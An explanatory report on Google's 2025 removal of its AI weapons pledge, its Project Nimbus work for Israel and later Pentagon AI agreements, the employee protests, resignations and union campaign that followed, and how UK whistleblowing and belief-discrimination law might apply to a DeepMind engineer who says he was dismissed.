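The pledge was in force from June 2018 to February 2025. Google signed the Nimbus contract in May 2021 and answered the request about aerial video in July 2024, both before it removed the pledge, so the removal cannot have made either possible.

A Google spokesperson told TIME in 2024 that the company complied with its AI Principles when making its technology available to customers. The former employee who complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission thinks Google broke them by helping with aerial video in July 2024. Removing the weapons pledge in 2025 does not settle that dispute in Google's favour, because Google's conduct should be judged by the principles that applied at the time.

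No published document links Google's removal of the pledge to its Israeli business, although The Washington Post had reported only weeks earlier on the company's rush to supply Israel's military. Google had kept both the contract and the pledge for almost four years without apparent difficulty. If the Israeli business influenced the decision, it was probably as one of several military markets that Google hoped to serve.

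The engineer's two grievances are therefore separate. He objects to Google's conduct in supplying Israeli forces, and would have grounds to do so even if the company had never published any principles. He also objects that the 2025 change removed a standard for judging that conduct, which would remain a grievance if Google had no Israeli customers. Restoring the pledge would not end Nimbus, which ran for years while the pledge was in place.

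The two grievances are connected because the pledge had let staff argue about Israel without first agreeing on the war. When nearly 200 DeepMind workers protested against military contracts in May 2024, they wrote that their letter was "not about the geopolitics of any particular conflict" and relied on Google's own rules. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, answered on the same terms that June, telling staff that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weaponry or mass surveillance, according to meeting notes that TIME reviewed.

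In the summer of 2025, a colleague who raised the same worry as the engineer was in a weaker position. Google could reply that it had weighed the benefits against the risks, and the colleague could not have checked this because Google does not publish such assessments. Employees are in the same position now, since ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' policies, recorded the 2025 wording as still in place on 24 September 2026.

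Under the old pledge, an employee who objected to a weapons system needed to show only what Google was building. The pledge did not stop Nimbus, and its wording left Google plenty of discretion, so its loss may seem small. Staff can also still appeal to international law or to the acceptable use policy, but those who rely on international law have to argue about what Israeli forces have done and why, on which the courts have yet to rule.

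## What military work has Google taken on since it dropped the pledge?

Google won its first large AI award from the US military five months after it removed the pledge, while the engineer was still at DeepMind. After he left, Google put Gemini on US defence workers' computers and then agreed to let the military use it on classified networks. None of this work is for Israel, so it mainly concerns his grievance about the pledge. It helps show whether the new AI Principles changed Google's work as well as its promises.

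### Awards before the engineer left

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the War Department, lists an agreement with Google in *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025). Google would develop prototypes of advanced AI for "warfighting and enterprise domains" for up to $200 million. The department committed just under $2 million at the signing and expected the work to finish in July 2026.

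Google presented the award mostly as a sale of computing. Kelly (2025), in *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*, said the Pentagon might use Google's AI chips, its data centres and Agentspace, a product for running AI agents. Documents that The Intercept later obtained through a lawsuit emphasised fighting more. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, reported that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI each agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended applications ranged from logistics to intelligence and automated decisions.

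The government blacked out much of the text, and Google did not answer questions about it, so it is unclear what Google built. TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’* lists the Maven Smart System among the platforms on which the four companies' AI would run, but that does not show that Gemini ran on it. Maven grew out of the drone-video project Google left in 2018.

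Google also sold the military ordinary cloud services. On 12 September 2025, within weeks of the engineer's departure, the US Army placed a $46.8 million order for Google's cloud, covering data up to the secret level, according to SAM Daily's *JWCC Google Cloud Platform IL 2-6 ECMA* (2025). That is more than 20 times what the Pentagon committed when it signed the AI award. Google Cloud also announced a $48 million contract with the Defense Logistics Agency, which manages the military's supply chains.

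### Gemini for three million people

On 9 December 2025, two or three months after the engineer left, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial AI models. The first model on it was Gemini, through a product called Gemini for Government. The General Services Administration, the US government's central purchasing agency, had announced that product in August for federal agencies in general, and it was not designed specially for soldiers (GSA, 2025).

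Google Cloud (2025) said the service would reach three million civilian and military personnel and support unclassified work, such as summarising policy handbooks and speeding up contracts. It also said Google would not use the Pentagon's data to train its public models. Google did not publish a price.

The Pentagon described the same product in more warlike terms. War Department (2025) predicted a cultural change that would "dominate the digital battlefield for years to come". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the software would help the military analyse video and imagery quickly, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Picks Google AI Platform for Its Millions of Employees* (2025). DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025) reported that officials intended the software for organisational, intelligence and warfighting uses.

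Google's account probably better describes what most users do, because the platform handles only unclassified data and most of the Pentagon's three million people do not plan attacks. But even Google's list of administrative tasks included "detailed risk assessments for operational planning", which could be for a troop movement.

The platform grew quickly, reaching 1.5 million daily users in June, according to *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026). Gemini was the only AI model on the platform until 31 August 2026, when ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it. The Pentagon's published counts of users and prompts do not show how many people use Gemini for intelligence or combat planning.

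### The classified agreement

Google signed the most contentious agreement on Monday 27 April 2026, the day more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse it. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reported that Google had amended an existing Pentagon contract. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026) identified that contract as the one worth $200 million. Neither Google nor the Pentagon has published a separate price for the amendment.

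Google gives the Pentagon access to Gemini through an API, which lets the Pentagon's own software send requests to the model. The military uses classified networks for work such as mission planning and weapons targeting, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) noted that Google had been offering Gemini for secret and top secret work since May 2025, while the engineer was still employed. The military does not seem to have taken up the offer at first, since Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's Claude was the only model available on the military's classified systems.

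On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* covers networks for secret and more highly classified data, and says the companies' AI will improve "situational understanding" and support decisions by "warfighters". Google's agreement is presumably the one it had signed four days earlier.

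Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that some of the eight firms were still finalising details and the Pentagon had given neither a starting date nor any payments. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Pentagon for the full contracts and any limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. She also asked whether the military uses AI to select targets (Warren, 2026). Her office's *Warren Presses DoD for Answers on Military AI Contracts* (2026) urged Google and six other companies to publish their contracts themselves.

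### What "any lawful government purpose" allows

The April agreement reportedly lets the Pentagon use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". A Pentagon official confirmed the "lawful use" language to the Washington Examiner (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026).

If a contract forbids using a model for autonomous weapons, a customer who does so breaks the contract even if the law permits such weapons. A lawful-purpose clause instead allows any use that is legal, including uses the law doesn't address. If the government later loosens the law, the customer can do more with the model without any change to the contract.

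US law gives the government wide latitude to use AI in weapons and surveillance. Warren noted that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. A Pentagon directive requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Pentagon can rewrite its directives. Legal experts told Nolan (2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*) that the government can legally buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI. In practice, that could amount to mass surveillance of Americans.

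According to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*, the agreement states that Gemini is not meant for "domestic mass surveillance" or for autonomous weapons, including target selection, and "should not be used for" either without "appropriate human oversight and control". Google says publicly, in almost the same words, that it supports a consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry "without appropriate human oversight".

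This wording is much weaker than a ban. "Should not" normally expresses a wish, and experts told Nolan that the sentence puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. The agreement reportedly does not define "appropriate", so an officer approving a long list of targets in a few minutes might count as oversight. The oversight condition can also apply to both subjects, which would allow even domestic mass surveillance with enough supervision. Because the sentence mentions only "domestic" surveillance, it does not cover systems for watching people abroad, the sort of use the engineer feared in Gaza.

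Google also gave up any right "to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". It could in theory still object to an unlawful use, but it would probably never learn of one, because the networks are cut off from the internet and Google cannot see the military's requests. Its staff had foreseen a similar problem with Nimbus.

The agreement also commits Google to adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. Some adjustment is reasonable, because a filter that refuses questions about explosives would hinder a bomb disposal team. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, told Nolan that Google would have to remove any safeguard that stopped the government from doing something lawful. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that OpenAI, by contrast, says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety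 mechanisms. Lawyers have seen only parts of either contract, so other clauses could reduce this difference.

### Google's defence and Anthropic's refusal

Google says it is proud to support national security and lists logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation, fleet maintenance and the defence of critical infrastructure as examples. It says that providing access to its commercial models on "industry-standard practices and terms" is a responsible approach. Google told the BBC in October 2026 that it reviews public-sector contracts against its acceptable use policies and AI Principles, according to EconoTimes.

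Few of Google's critics would object to the examples, but the contract does not limit the Pentagon to them. The argument about commercial models is stronger, because a company that sells the same general-purpose technology to everyone is less involved in any one use than a company that builds a weapon. But that argument fits the API access better than the 2025 award, which paid for military prototypes. Promising to change safety settings for one customer also makes the product less standard.

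Anthropic had won an award on the same terms in July 2025, but refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled it a "supply-chain risk" and ordered staff to remove its products, which a federal judge ruled "illegal and baseless" in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). But the next month the Pentagon was still preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

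### What the 2018 pledge would have barred

The table shows how the pledge would apply to the uses that these agreements make possible. The press has not documented the military using Gemini for most of them.

| Use of Gemini | Under the 2018 pledge | Under the April 2026 terms, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Office work, translation, logistics, cyber defence | Allowed | Allowed |
| Analysing drone video or intelligence reports | In doubt; it depended on the purpose and, for surveillance, on accepted norms | Allowed if lawful |
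| Suggesting targets for a person to approve | Barred for a system built for this; in doubt for a standard model | Allowed if lawful |
| Weapons that choose and attack targets on their own | Barred | Discouraged without "appropriate" oversight |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Barred if it violated accepted norms | Discouraged, at least without oversight |
| Mass surveillance of people abroad | Barred if it violated accepted norms | Allowed if lawful |

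Google therefore did not need to change its principles for GenAI.mil's everyday uses. The pledge would have mattered most for the classified agreement, which outsiders can see least of. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that models like Gemini are still too large and slow to run inside something like a drone, so the row on autonomous weapons may matter more for later models. Software that suggests targets to people avoids this limit because it does not have to run inside a weapon.

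### Did dropping the pledge make the difference?

No published document connects Google's removal of the pledge to its later military agreements, though the order of events fits the idea that the removal opened the way for them. Google removed the pledge in February 2025, won an award that mentioned "warfighting" in July, and accepted the lawful-purpose clause in April 2026. But the Pentagon only began signing such contracts with the leading AI companies in mid-2025, so Google had no earlier chance to accept or refuse one. The lack of similar deals before 2025 is therefore not evidence that the pledge had been holding Google back.

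Google also expanded its military business while the pledge was in force. In December 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, under which the Army placed its September 2025 order. The 2021 Nimbus contract is an even closer precedent. If the Israeli Finance Ministry reads it correctly, Israel may make almost any lawful use of Google's services, so the pledge did not stop Google from accepting such terms when they were secret.

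Pressure from the Pentagon and from competitors probably explains much of the change. The Pentagon demanded that all its AI suppliers accept the lawful-purpose clause, and OpenAI and xAI did so before Google. OpenAI had dropped its own ban on "military and warfare" uses in 2024, a year before Google changed its principles.

Google entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to build software for steering swarms of autonomous drones by voice, and got past an early stage before withdrawing on 11 February 2026. It officially cited a lack of resources, but The Next Web reported that records reviewed by Bloomberg showed an internal ethics review had come first. If the drones were to carry weapons, the 2018 pledge would have given Google a strong reason not to enter. The episode suggests that the new principles let Google compete for such work and that its reviewers can still object.

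Google therefore probably didn't need to drop the pledge for the cloud orders or GenAI.mil, but dropping it made the April agreement easier to sign. If the pledge had still been on its website, Google would have had to seek binding limits on weapons and surveillance, as Anthropic did, or explain to its staff how a contract that reportedly has no enforceable limit on weapons was consistent with a promise not to build them.

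## Who else at Google raised these grievances, and what happened to them?

Google employees had been protesting Project Nimbus for almost four years when the engineer left. Hundreds have signed letters about Nimbus or Google's other military work, and there are no press reports of Google dismissing anyone just for signing. But it has dismissed employees who protested at its offices and events, including about 50 in April 2024, and others have resigned.

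### What the letters and the vote counted

| Protest | Who took part | Number | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, October 2021 | Google and Amazon workers, anonymously | More than 90 at Google and 300 at Amazon when published | Project Nimbus |
| Internal letter, May 2024 | DeepMind staff | Nearly 200, about 5 percent of the laboratory | Military contracts in general |
| Letter to Sundar Pichai, April 2026 | Google employees | More than 600 | Classified work for the US military |
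| Vote, spring 2026 | Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind | 98 percent in favour | Seeking union recognition |

These numbers overlap, since one person may have signed two letters and also voted. The engineer's own petition, about the change to the AI Principles, drew several hundred more signatures.

The 2021 letter is the closest to his grievance about Israel, but its signatories wrote it two years before the Gaza war began. Most of them worked at Amazon. The Guardian published the letter without their names because they feared retaliation. Campaigners soon counted more than 500 supporters at Amazon and Google, and the letter grew into No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign to end Nimbus.

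The DeepMind staff who signed in May 2024 wanted the lab's leaders to investigate whether armies and weapons makers were using its technology, and to cut off any that were. They also asked for a new body to prevent such use in future. In August 2024, TIME reported that Google had done none of this.

The April 2026 letter drew the most Google signatures of the three, and a DeepMind researcher told Nolan a week later that the count had reached about 1,000. Alphabet employs roughly 190,000 people, so even 1,000 signers would be about half of one percent of the staff. But the count is a poor measure of opinion, since the same researcher said that some colleagues didn't know about the letter and that many didn't know about the agreement itself, because Google had never clearly told staff about it.

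Staff protest had worked better in 2018, when Google gave up Project Maven. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that the company had since closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. She also thought layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened employees' bargaining power. If she is right about the mailing lists, their closure may help explain why an employee would print flyers to reach colleagues.

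### The bid for union recognition

The union campaign is closest to the engineer's position because it includes both of his grievances. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the staff want to stop the Israeli military and the US Defense Department from using Google's AI, and to bring back the 2018 pledge. They also want an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. The union said the wider campaign would include protests and "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini.

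The 98 percent vote included only DeepMind employees who already belonged to the Communication Workers Union's technology branch, according to the union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). A large majority was likely, because people who join a union usually want their employer to recognise it. The share also means little without the number of voters. About 300 London staff had been seeking to join in April 2025. If all of them had joined and voted, 98 percent would be 294 people, or just under 30 percent of the roughly 1,000 staff the unions wanted to represent.

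Google first replied in May 2026 that "there has been no vote to unionize", which is true of the staff as a whole. The unions had given it ten working days to answer. On 20 May, Google said it had refused voluntary recognition but would negotiate through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. That opened a period of 20 working days for talks, which the two sides could extend, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). The union welcomed the offer.

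AFP's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* quotes a Google DeepMind spokesperson declining a request "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday". UK law can compel an employer to bargain with a recognised union only on these subjects, so even a complete victory would not oblige Google to negotiate over Nimbus or the weapons pledge. Recognition could still give staff more influence, and one DeepMind researcher told Nolan that they hoped for a role in ethics reviews or decisions about releasing AI, or even a seat on Alphabet's board.

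After the talks failed, the two unions applied on 12 November 2026 to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order an employer to recognise a union, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. They asked it to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union complained that management had left the talks to HR staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google's spokesperson, Tom Hewett, said the company had listened to supporters and opponents of the union and had "acted in good faith from the outset".

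The same unions had made an earlier application concerning Google UK. The Central Arbitration Committee published its *CAC Outcome* (2025) that November, within weeks of the engineer's departure. The application cannot have led to recognition, because Google said in May 2026 that neither DeepMind nor Google UK had a recognised union.

Staff now expect a ballot soon. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the union would represent 1,200 London employees and needs more votes for than against. The organisers hope that over half of those employees will vote. Steinhorn attributes much of the original impetus to concern about the Israeli military's use of DeepMind's technology in Gaza, though one organiser joined because AI helps authoritarian governments in general. As of early December, there are no reports that the committee has ordered the ballot.

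Google is also letting another union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) links this to a new law that gives unions a right to enter workplaces, so the access is weak evidence that Google has become friendlier to unions.

### Koren, the sit-ins and a lawsuit in New York

Google has treated some American protesters more harshly. Ariel Koren, a marketing manager for its education products, helped lead the 2021 campaign against Nimbus. She said that soon after she voiced her concerns, Google told her that her role was moving to São Paulo and gave her 17 days to relocate or lose her job. She didn't have to move, because the new location let her work remotely. She announced her resignation in August 2022, after seven years at the company, and accused it of retaliation.

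The National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that protects employees who act together over working conditions, investigated Koren's case and dismissed it, according to *Google worker who opposed contract with Israel quits* (Botros, 2022). Google said its own investigation had also found no retaliation. The dismissal counts against her claim, but the board was applying American labour law and did not have to decide whether moving her job was reasonable.

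In March 2024 Google dismissed a Google Cloud engineer who had shouted "I refuse to build technology that empowers genocide" at a company event. The DeepMind engineer made a very similar accusation on a flyer, but handing a flyer to a colleague usually is not disruptive the way shouting at an event is.

A month later, on 16 April 2024, dozens of employees held sit-ins against Nimbus at Google's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California. Some occupied the office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, and streamed the protest live. Nine faced trespassing charges. Google dismissed 28 people at first, and the total passed 50 within days. It said that protesters had disrupted its offices and impeded other employees' work. No Tech for Apartheid said that some of those dismissed had taken no direct part, which Google denied. If the campaign is right, Google punished some people for their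 association with the protest, not for disruption.

One of the New York protesters, an Arab woman named Skaf, had worked at Google since 2009. She helped plan the sit-in, where participants gave speeches and handed out leaflets, and her employment ended the next day. She sued Google for retaliation, and on 29 July 2026 a federal judge, Jesse Furman, dismissed part of the suit and let the rest proceed. Reason published extracts from the ruling that set out her allegations.

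Skaf says she asked in 2021 whether Nimbus complied with the AI Principles, and that Google "informally flagged" her but did not reprimand her. Five days after the Hamas attack of October 2023, the moderators of Google's internal forums advised staff to avoid discussing events in Israel and Palestine. That December, she says, the moderators left up a colleague's message that "Israel will prevail", apparently because it predated the advice. They removed her post that "Palestine will prevail" and temporarily banned her from the platform.

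In March 2024 she published a post asking whether Google should cancel Nimbus to avoid complicity in war crimes. Two days later, Google's security staff told her that a press article had included her name, workplace and internal profile picture. She complained to Google about this and about ethnic harassment by colleagues. She alleges that Google retaliated at once by abandoning talks about a transfer that could have led to promotion.

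American discrimination law protects employees who report ethnic harassment, but it does not generally protect those who protest against their employer's customers. Skaf did both within about six weeks, so the decision to let part of her suit proceed does not establish that Google had to tolerate the sit-in. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a suit at this stage also assumes that the facts it alleges are true. Google can still contest them, and no court has found that it retaliated against her.

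### Sofia Liguori's protest

Sofia Liguori's case is a closer comparison, because she worked at the same London laboratory and began her protest during the engineer's last weeks there. When she joined DeepMind in May 2023, she knew nothing about Nimbus. She worked on using AI to route electricity through power grids more efficiently, which was far removed from military use. She learned more about the contract while on maternity leave with her first child.

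Shortly after she returned in August 2025, she sent her immediate colleagues a letter urging them to act. "This team is full of mothers," she wrote, and described how it felt to become one while watching children die in Gaza. She asked how a team that looks for beneficial uses of AI could do its work without even talking about Nimbus. The website openDemocracy has seen the letter.

She then asked to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused, according to Breese. After that, she began posting news articles in internal channels, and by her account moderators deleted those containing the word "genocide". Skaf's complaint describes similar restrictions in the United States two years earlier. The two accounts make it more likely that Google restricted discussion of the war as a matter of policy, though both come from critics of the company.

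Liguori stayed for another year. She signed the April 2026 letter against the Pentagon agreement. She stopped working the day after the agreement became public, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on 20 October.

In her resignation letter, which urged colleagues to "stay human", she wrote that she no longer believed DeepMind's technology would have "a net positive impact on society". She called the race to deploy AI agents in present conditions a terrible idea. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she objected to Google's military contracts with both Israel and the United States. She shared the dismissed engineer's grievance about Israel, but she also left over the Pentagon agreement and her doubts about the whole direction of AI.

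The engineer's flyer asked colleagues whether their pay was worth it. Liguori eventually decided hers was not worth it, even though her own project had a peaceful purpose. She told Ette Media, in *Public still unaware of Google’s complicity* (2026), that she felt part of the company's "ethics washing", meaning that her work on energy made Google look better than it was. It is not publicly known whether she saw the flyer.

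### The lifetime ban on criticism

Liguori had been ready for Google to fire her and worried more about being sued, but she spoke to the press anyway. Many DeepMind employees signed a non-disparagement clause as a condition of employment. It forbids them to criticise the company publicly and has no end date.

Her departure prompted other DeepMind staff to check their contracts. Dozens joined an internal discussion of the clause, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026), which summarizes a Washington Post report. One employee argued that the public often learns about harm from AI only when insiders speak. Another thought that the clause might be unenforceable but that Google used it "to basically intimidate people".

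In early November 2026 a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. Google also said it had changed new employees' contracts, but researchers want it to amend the old ones too, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Their demand is reasonable, because an executive's assurance is easier to withdraw than a contract is to change. The assurance as reported also covers only people who have left, so it does little for a current employee who wants to speak publicly about Nimbus.

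The engineer may have signed the same clause. He gave his account to the Guardian about six months before Google offered this assurance. Google has not said whether it considered enforcing the clause against him.

### Resignations over the Pentagon agreement

Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, spent two months trying to prevent Google's classified agreement with the Pentagon. Senior managers insisted to him that the company would not sign. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he says he sent a proposal to Demis Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff, but nothing came of it before Google signed the agreement. Turner then criticised the terms on X under his own name, calling them "shameful", and later left the company.

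Turner mainly objects that the agreement contains no binding restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He does not reject all military work. He argues in one of his essay's headings that Google can work with Western democracies without giving in to every demand Donald Trump makes. Someone who agrees with him could accept a defence contract with firm limits, and would need to know more about Nimbus before objecting to it. The engineer's case is based on what Israeli forces have done in Gaza, so better wording about autonomous weapons would not address it.

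Turner's position is closer to the engineer's on the weapons pledge. In Transformer's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind Pentagon deal then quit*, he argues that the 2025 change to the AI Principles and the Pentagon agreement both appear to violate a pledge that Hassabis and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, had taken. He thinks signatories still at the company should explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, say that they no longer hold to it, or leave.

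Others left over the same agreement. In June 2026, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026) reported that a Google director had resigned over the company's military AI contracts. In October the BBC spoke to several DeepMind employees, some of whom had recently resigned over the company's military work, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). These resignations should count as support for the engineer's grievance about Israel only if the person who resigned raised that grievance, as Liguori did.

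Employees who welcome the military contracts have said little in public, perhaps because the company already does what they want. Some of Skaf's colleagues reacted angrily to her posts about Nimbus, which suggests they were hostile to the protest but not necessarily that they supported the contract. Google says it has also heard from staff who oppose the union, but they may oppose military work too. Many employees probably share Turner's view that the customer and the limits both matter, but nobody has published a survey of how many do.

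### How far the other cases help with the engineer's

Google says it does not dismiss people for opinions they share in line with its policies. Its treatment of Liguori and Turner is consistent with that. She told colleagues that their company was complicit in genocide and remained an employee for more than a year, and he publicly attacked the Pentagon agreement and then left voluntarily. By Google's account, most of the people it is known to have dismissed in 2024 had disrupted an office or an event. But if moderators delete posts for containing the word "genocide", the policies may prevent staff from making the engineer's central claim.

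The engineer's protest falls somewhere between Liguori's posts and the sit-ins. He handed out flyers in the office, but there are no reports that he occupied a room, interrupted a meeting or stopped anyone from working. If Google did dismiss him over the flyers, it treated him more severely than most employees who criticised its military work without causing disruption. The other cases don't establish whether he ignored an instruction or resigned.

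The American dismissals are a particularly weak guide to the DeepMind case, because employers in most of the United States can dismiss people without giving a reason, whereas British managers have to consider unfair dismissal claims. Even Liguori's case is an imperfect comparison, because her managers may have been unusually careful with an employee who had just returned from maternity leave, or more tolerant than his. The known cases are also a skewed sample, because they exclude anyone who left quietly or signed a confidential settlement.

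Evidence about the engineer's fellow organisers would be more useful. If he helped organise the petition, as Foxglove says, other people presumably did too, and some of them may have handed out flyers in the same offices. If Google took no action against them, the petition would be a less likely reason for his departure. If several of them lost their jobs in the same months, Google would find it much harder to present his departure as an isolated resignation.

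## Does UK employment law protect a worker who raises these grievances?

UK employment law restricts an employer's power to punish a worker for reporting wrongdoing or for expressing a religious or philosophical belief, but it gives workers no general right to protest against their employer's customers. The engineer relies on both protections. The whistleblowing rules fit his complaint about Israeli forces much better than his complaint about the weapons pledge, and they are hard to apply to flyers addressed to colleagues. The belief rules could cover everything he did, but they leave Google some room to object to how he did it.

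### Did Google dismiss him?

Google says it concluded that the engineer had resigned, which he denies. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, an employer dismisses an employee by ending the contract, with or without notice. A resignation also counts as a dismissal, known as constructive dismissal, if the employer had broken the contract so seriously that the employee could leave without notice.

If the engineer sent a letter of resignation, Google can answer much of the case by pointing to it. An ambiguous remark in a meeting would be harder to rely on. In Omar v Epping Forest District Citizens Advice (2023), the Employment Appeal Tribunal, which hears appeals from employment tribunals, held that the test is whether a reasonable bystander in the listener's position would have understood the speaker to be resigning and to really mean it.

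Google's position would be weakest if it inferred a resignation from his conduct, such as staying away from work or handing out more flyers. In London Transport Executive v Clarke (1981), the Court of Appeal rejected the idea that employees who break their contracts dismiss themselves. The contract ends only when the employer decides to treat the breach as final, and that decision is a dismissal.

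The engineer has to prove that Google dismissed him. The table shows how much each claim depends on this, and how closely he must connect his protest to what Google did.

| Claim | If Google dismissed him | If he freely resigned | Part the protest must have played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unfair dismissal | Google must show a fair reason and must have acted reasonably | Fails | None in particular |
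| Unfair dismissal for whistleblowing | Succeeds if he proves the reason | Fails | The only or main reason |
| Whistleblowing detriment | Covers earlier treatment, such as pressure from HR | Still covers earlier treatment | A material influence |
| Belief discrimination | Covers the dismissal and earlier treatment | Covers earlier treatment only | A material influence |

Section 47B of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* protects a whistleblower from "any detriment" but excludes a detriment that amounts to dismissing an employee. In November 2025, the Court of Appeal confirmed in Rice v Wicked Vision that an employee can still claim that a particular manager's decision to dismiss was a detriment, and hold the employer responsible for it. That could help the engineer, because it is easier to prove that whistleblowing influenced a decision than that it was the main reason for it.

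Ordinary unfair dismissal claims normally require two years' service. This requirement does not apply to discrimination claims, or to unfair dismissal claims where the main reason for the dismissal was whistleblowing or related to the employee's political opinions.

### What a whistleblower has to show

Parliament added the whistleblowing rules to the 1996 Act in 1998, after scandals and disasters in which staff had often known something was wrong. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) writes in its guide to the rules that these employees kept quiet because they feared the consequences.

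To make a protected disclosure under the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, a worker must disclose information that they reasonably believe "tends to show" one of several kinds of wrongdoing, and must reasonably believe that disclosing it is in the public interest (section 43B). They must also make the disclosure to someone the Act permits, such as their employer.

The engineer's posts and emails about Israeli forces could meet the public interest test fairly easily, since civilian deaths in a war matter to far more people than Google's staff. It is less clear whether he disclosed information, and nobody has published the messages. In Kilraine v London Borough of Wandsworth (2018), the Court of Appeal held that an allegation can count as information if it is factual and specific enough. A post that explained that Israel's Ministry of Defense buys AI tools from Google, and described what Israeli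 forces were doing in Gaza, would have a good chance of qualifying, unlike one that accused Google of complicity without giving any facts.

Under the Act, drawing someone's attention to information they already have counts as disclosing it, so the claim does not fail just because Google's managers already knew about Project Nimbus.

The engineer needs to have reasonably believed that his information tended to show wrongdoing, but he does not have to prove that Israeli forces committed genocide. By the summer of 2025 he could point to the International Court of Justice's interim orders and the conclusions of several human rights groups. Google could answer that those documents were about Israel's conduct, and that he also needed reasonable grounds for connecting that conduct to Google. By that summer he also had access to press reports on the ministry's requests for AI and on the warnings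 Google's staff gave before the company signed Nimbus.

### Can a company have a duty to prevent genocide?

According to Foxglove, the engineer argues that Google was failing to comply with a legal obligation to prevent genocide. The Act covers a person's failure to comply with a legal obligation "to which he is subject", so it matters whether such a duty can bind a company.

The wording of the Genocide Convention weakens his case because its first article places the duty to prevent and punish genocide on the states that joined the treaty, and companies cannot join. In its 2007 judgment on the Srebrenica massacre, the International Court of Justice also described a duty of states, which must use all means reasonably available to them once they learn, or should have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. British courts do not generally enforce a treaty that Parliament has not made part of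 domestic law, and no UK statute requires private companies to prevent genocide abroad. The whistleblowing rules cover breaches of foreign law, but the Act refers to the law of a "country or territory", which does not obviously include a treaty between states.

He has a better argument for a narrower duty not to help. The Convention requires states to punish complicity in genocide, including by private individuals, and the UK does so through the International Criminal Court Act 2001. Under that Act, a person who acts in England or Wales to assist genocide, a crime against humanity or a war crime abroad can commit an offence. The word "person" in UK statutes normally includes a company, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

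A prosecution would still be very difficult. It would need the Attorney General's consent, and prosecutors would generally have to prove that the helper knew the essential facts of the crime and intended to assist. To convict a company, they would have to prove that people senior enough to represent it had that knowledge and intent. Google would say that it sold general-purpose technology and could see little of how customers used it. Its staff had foreseen that Nimbus might contribute to human rights violations, but foreseeing a risk is not the same as knowing of a crime. If prosecutors alleged complicity in war crimes rather than genocide, they would not have to show that anyone intended to destroy a group.

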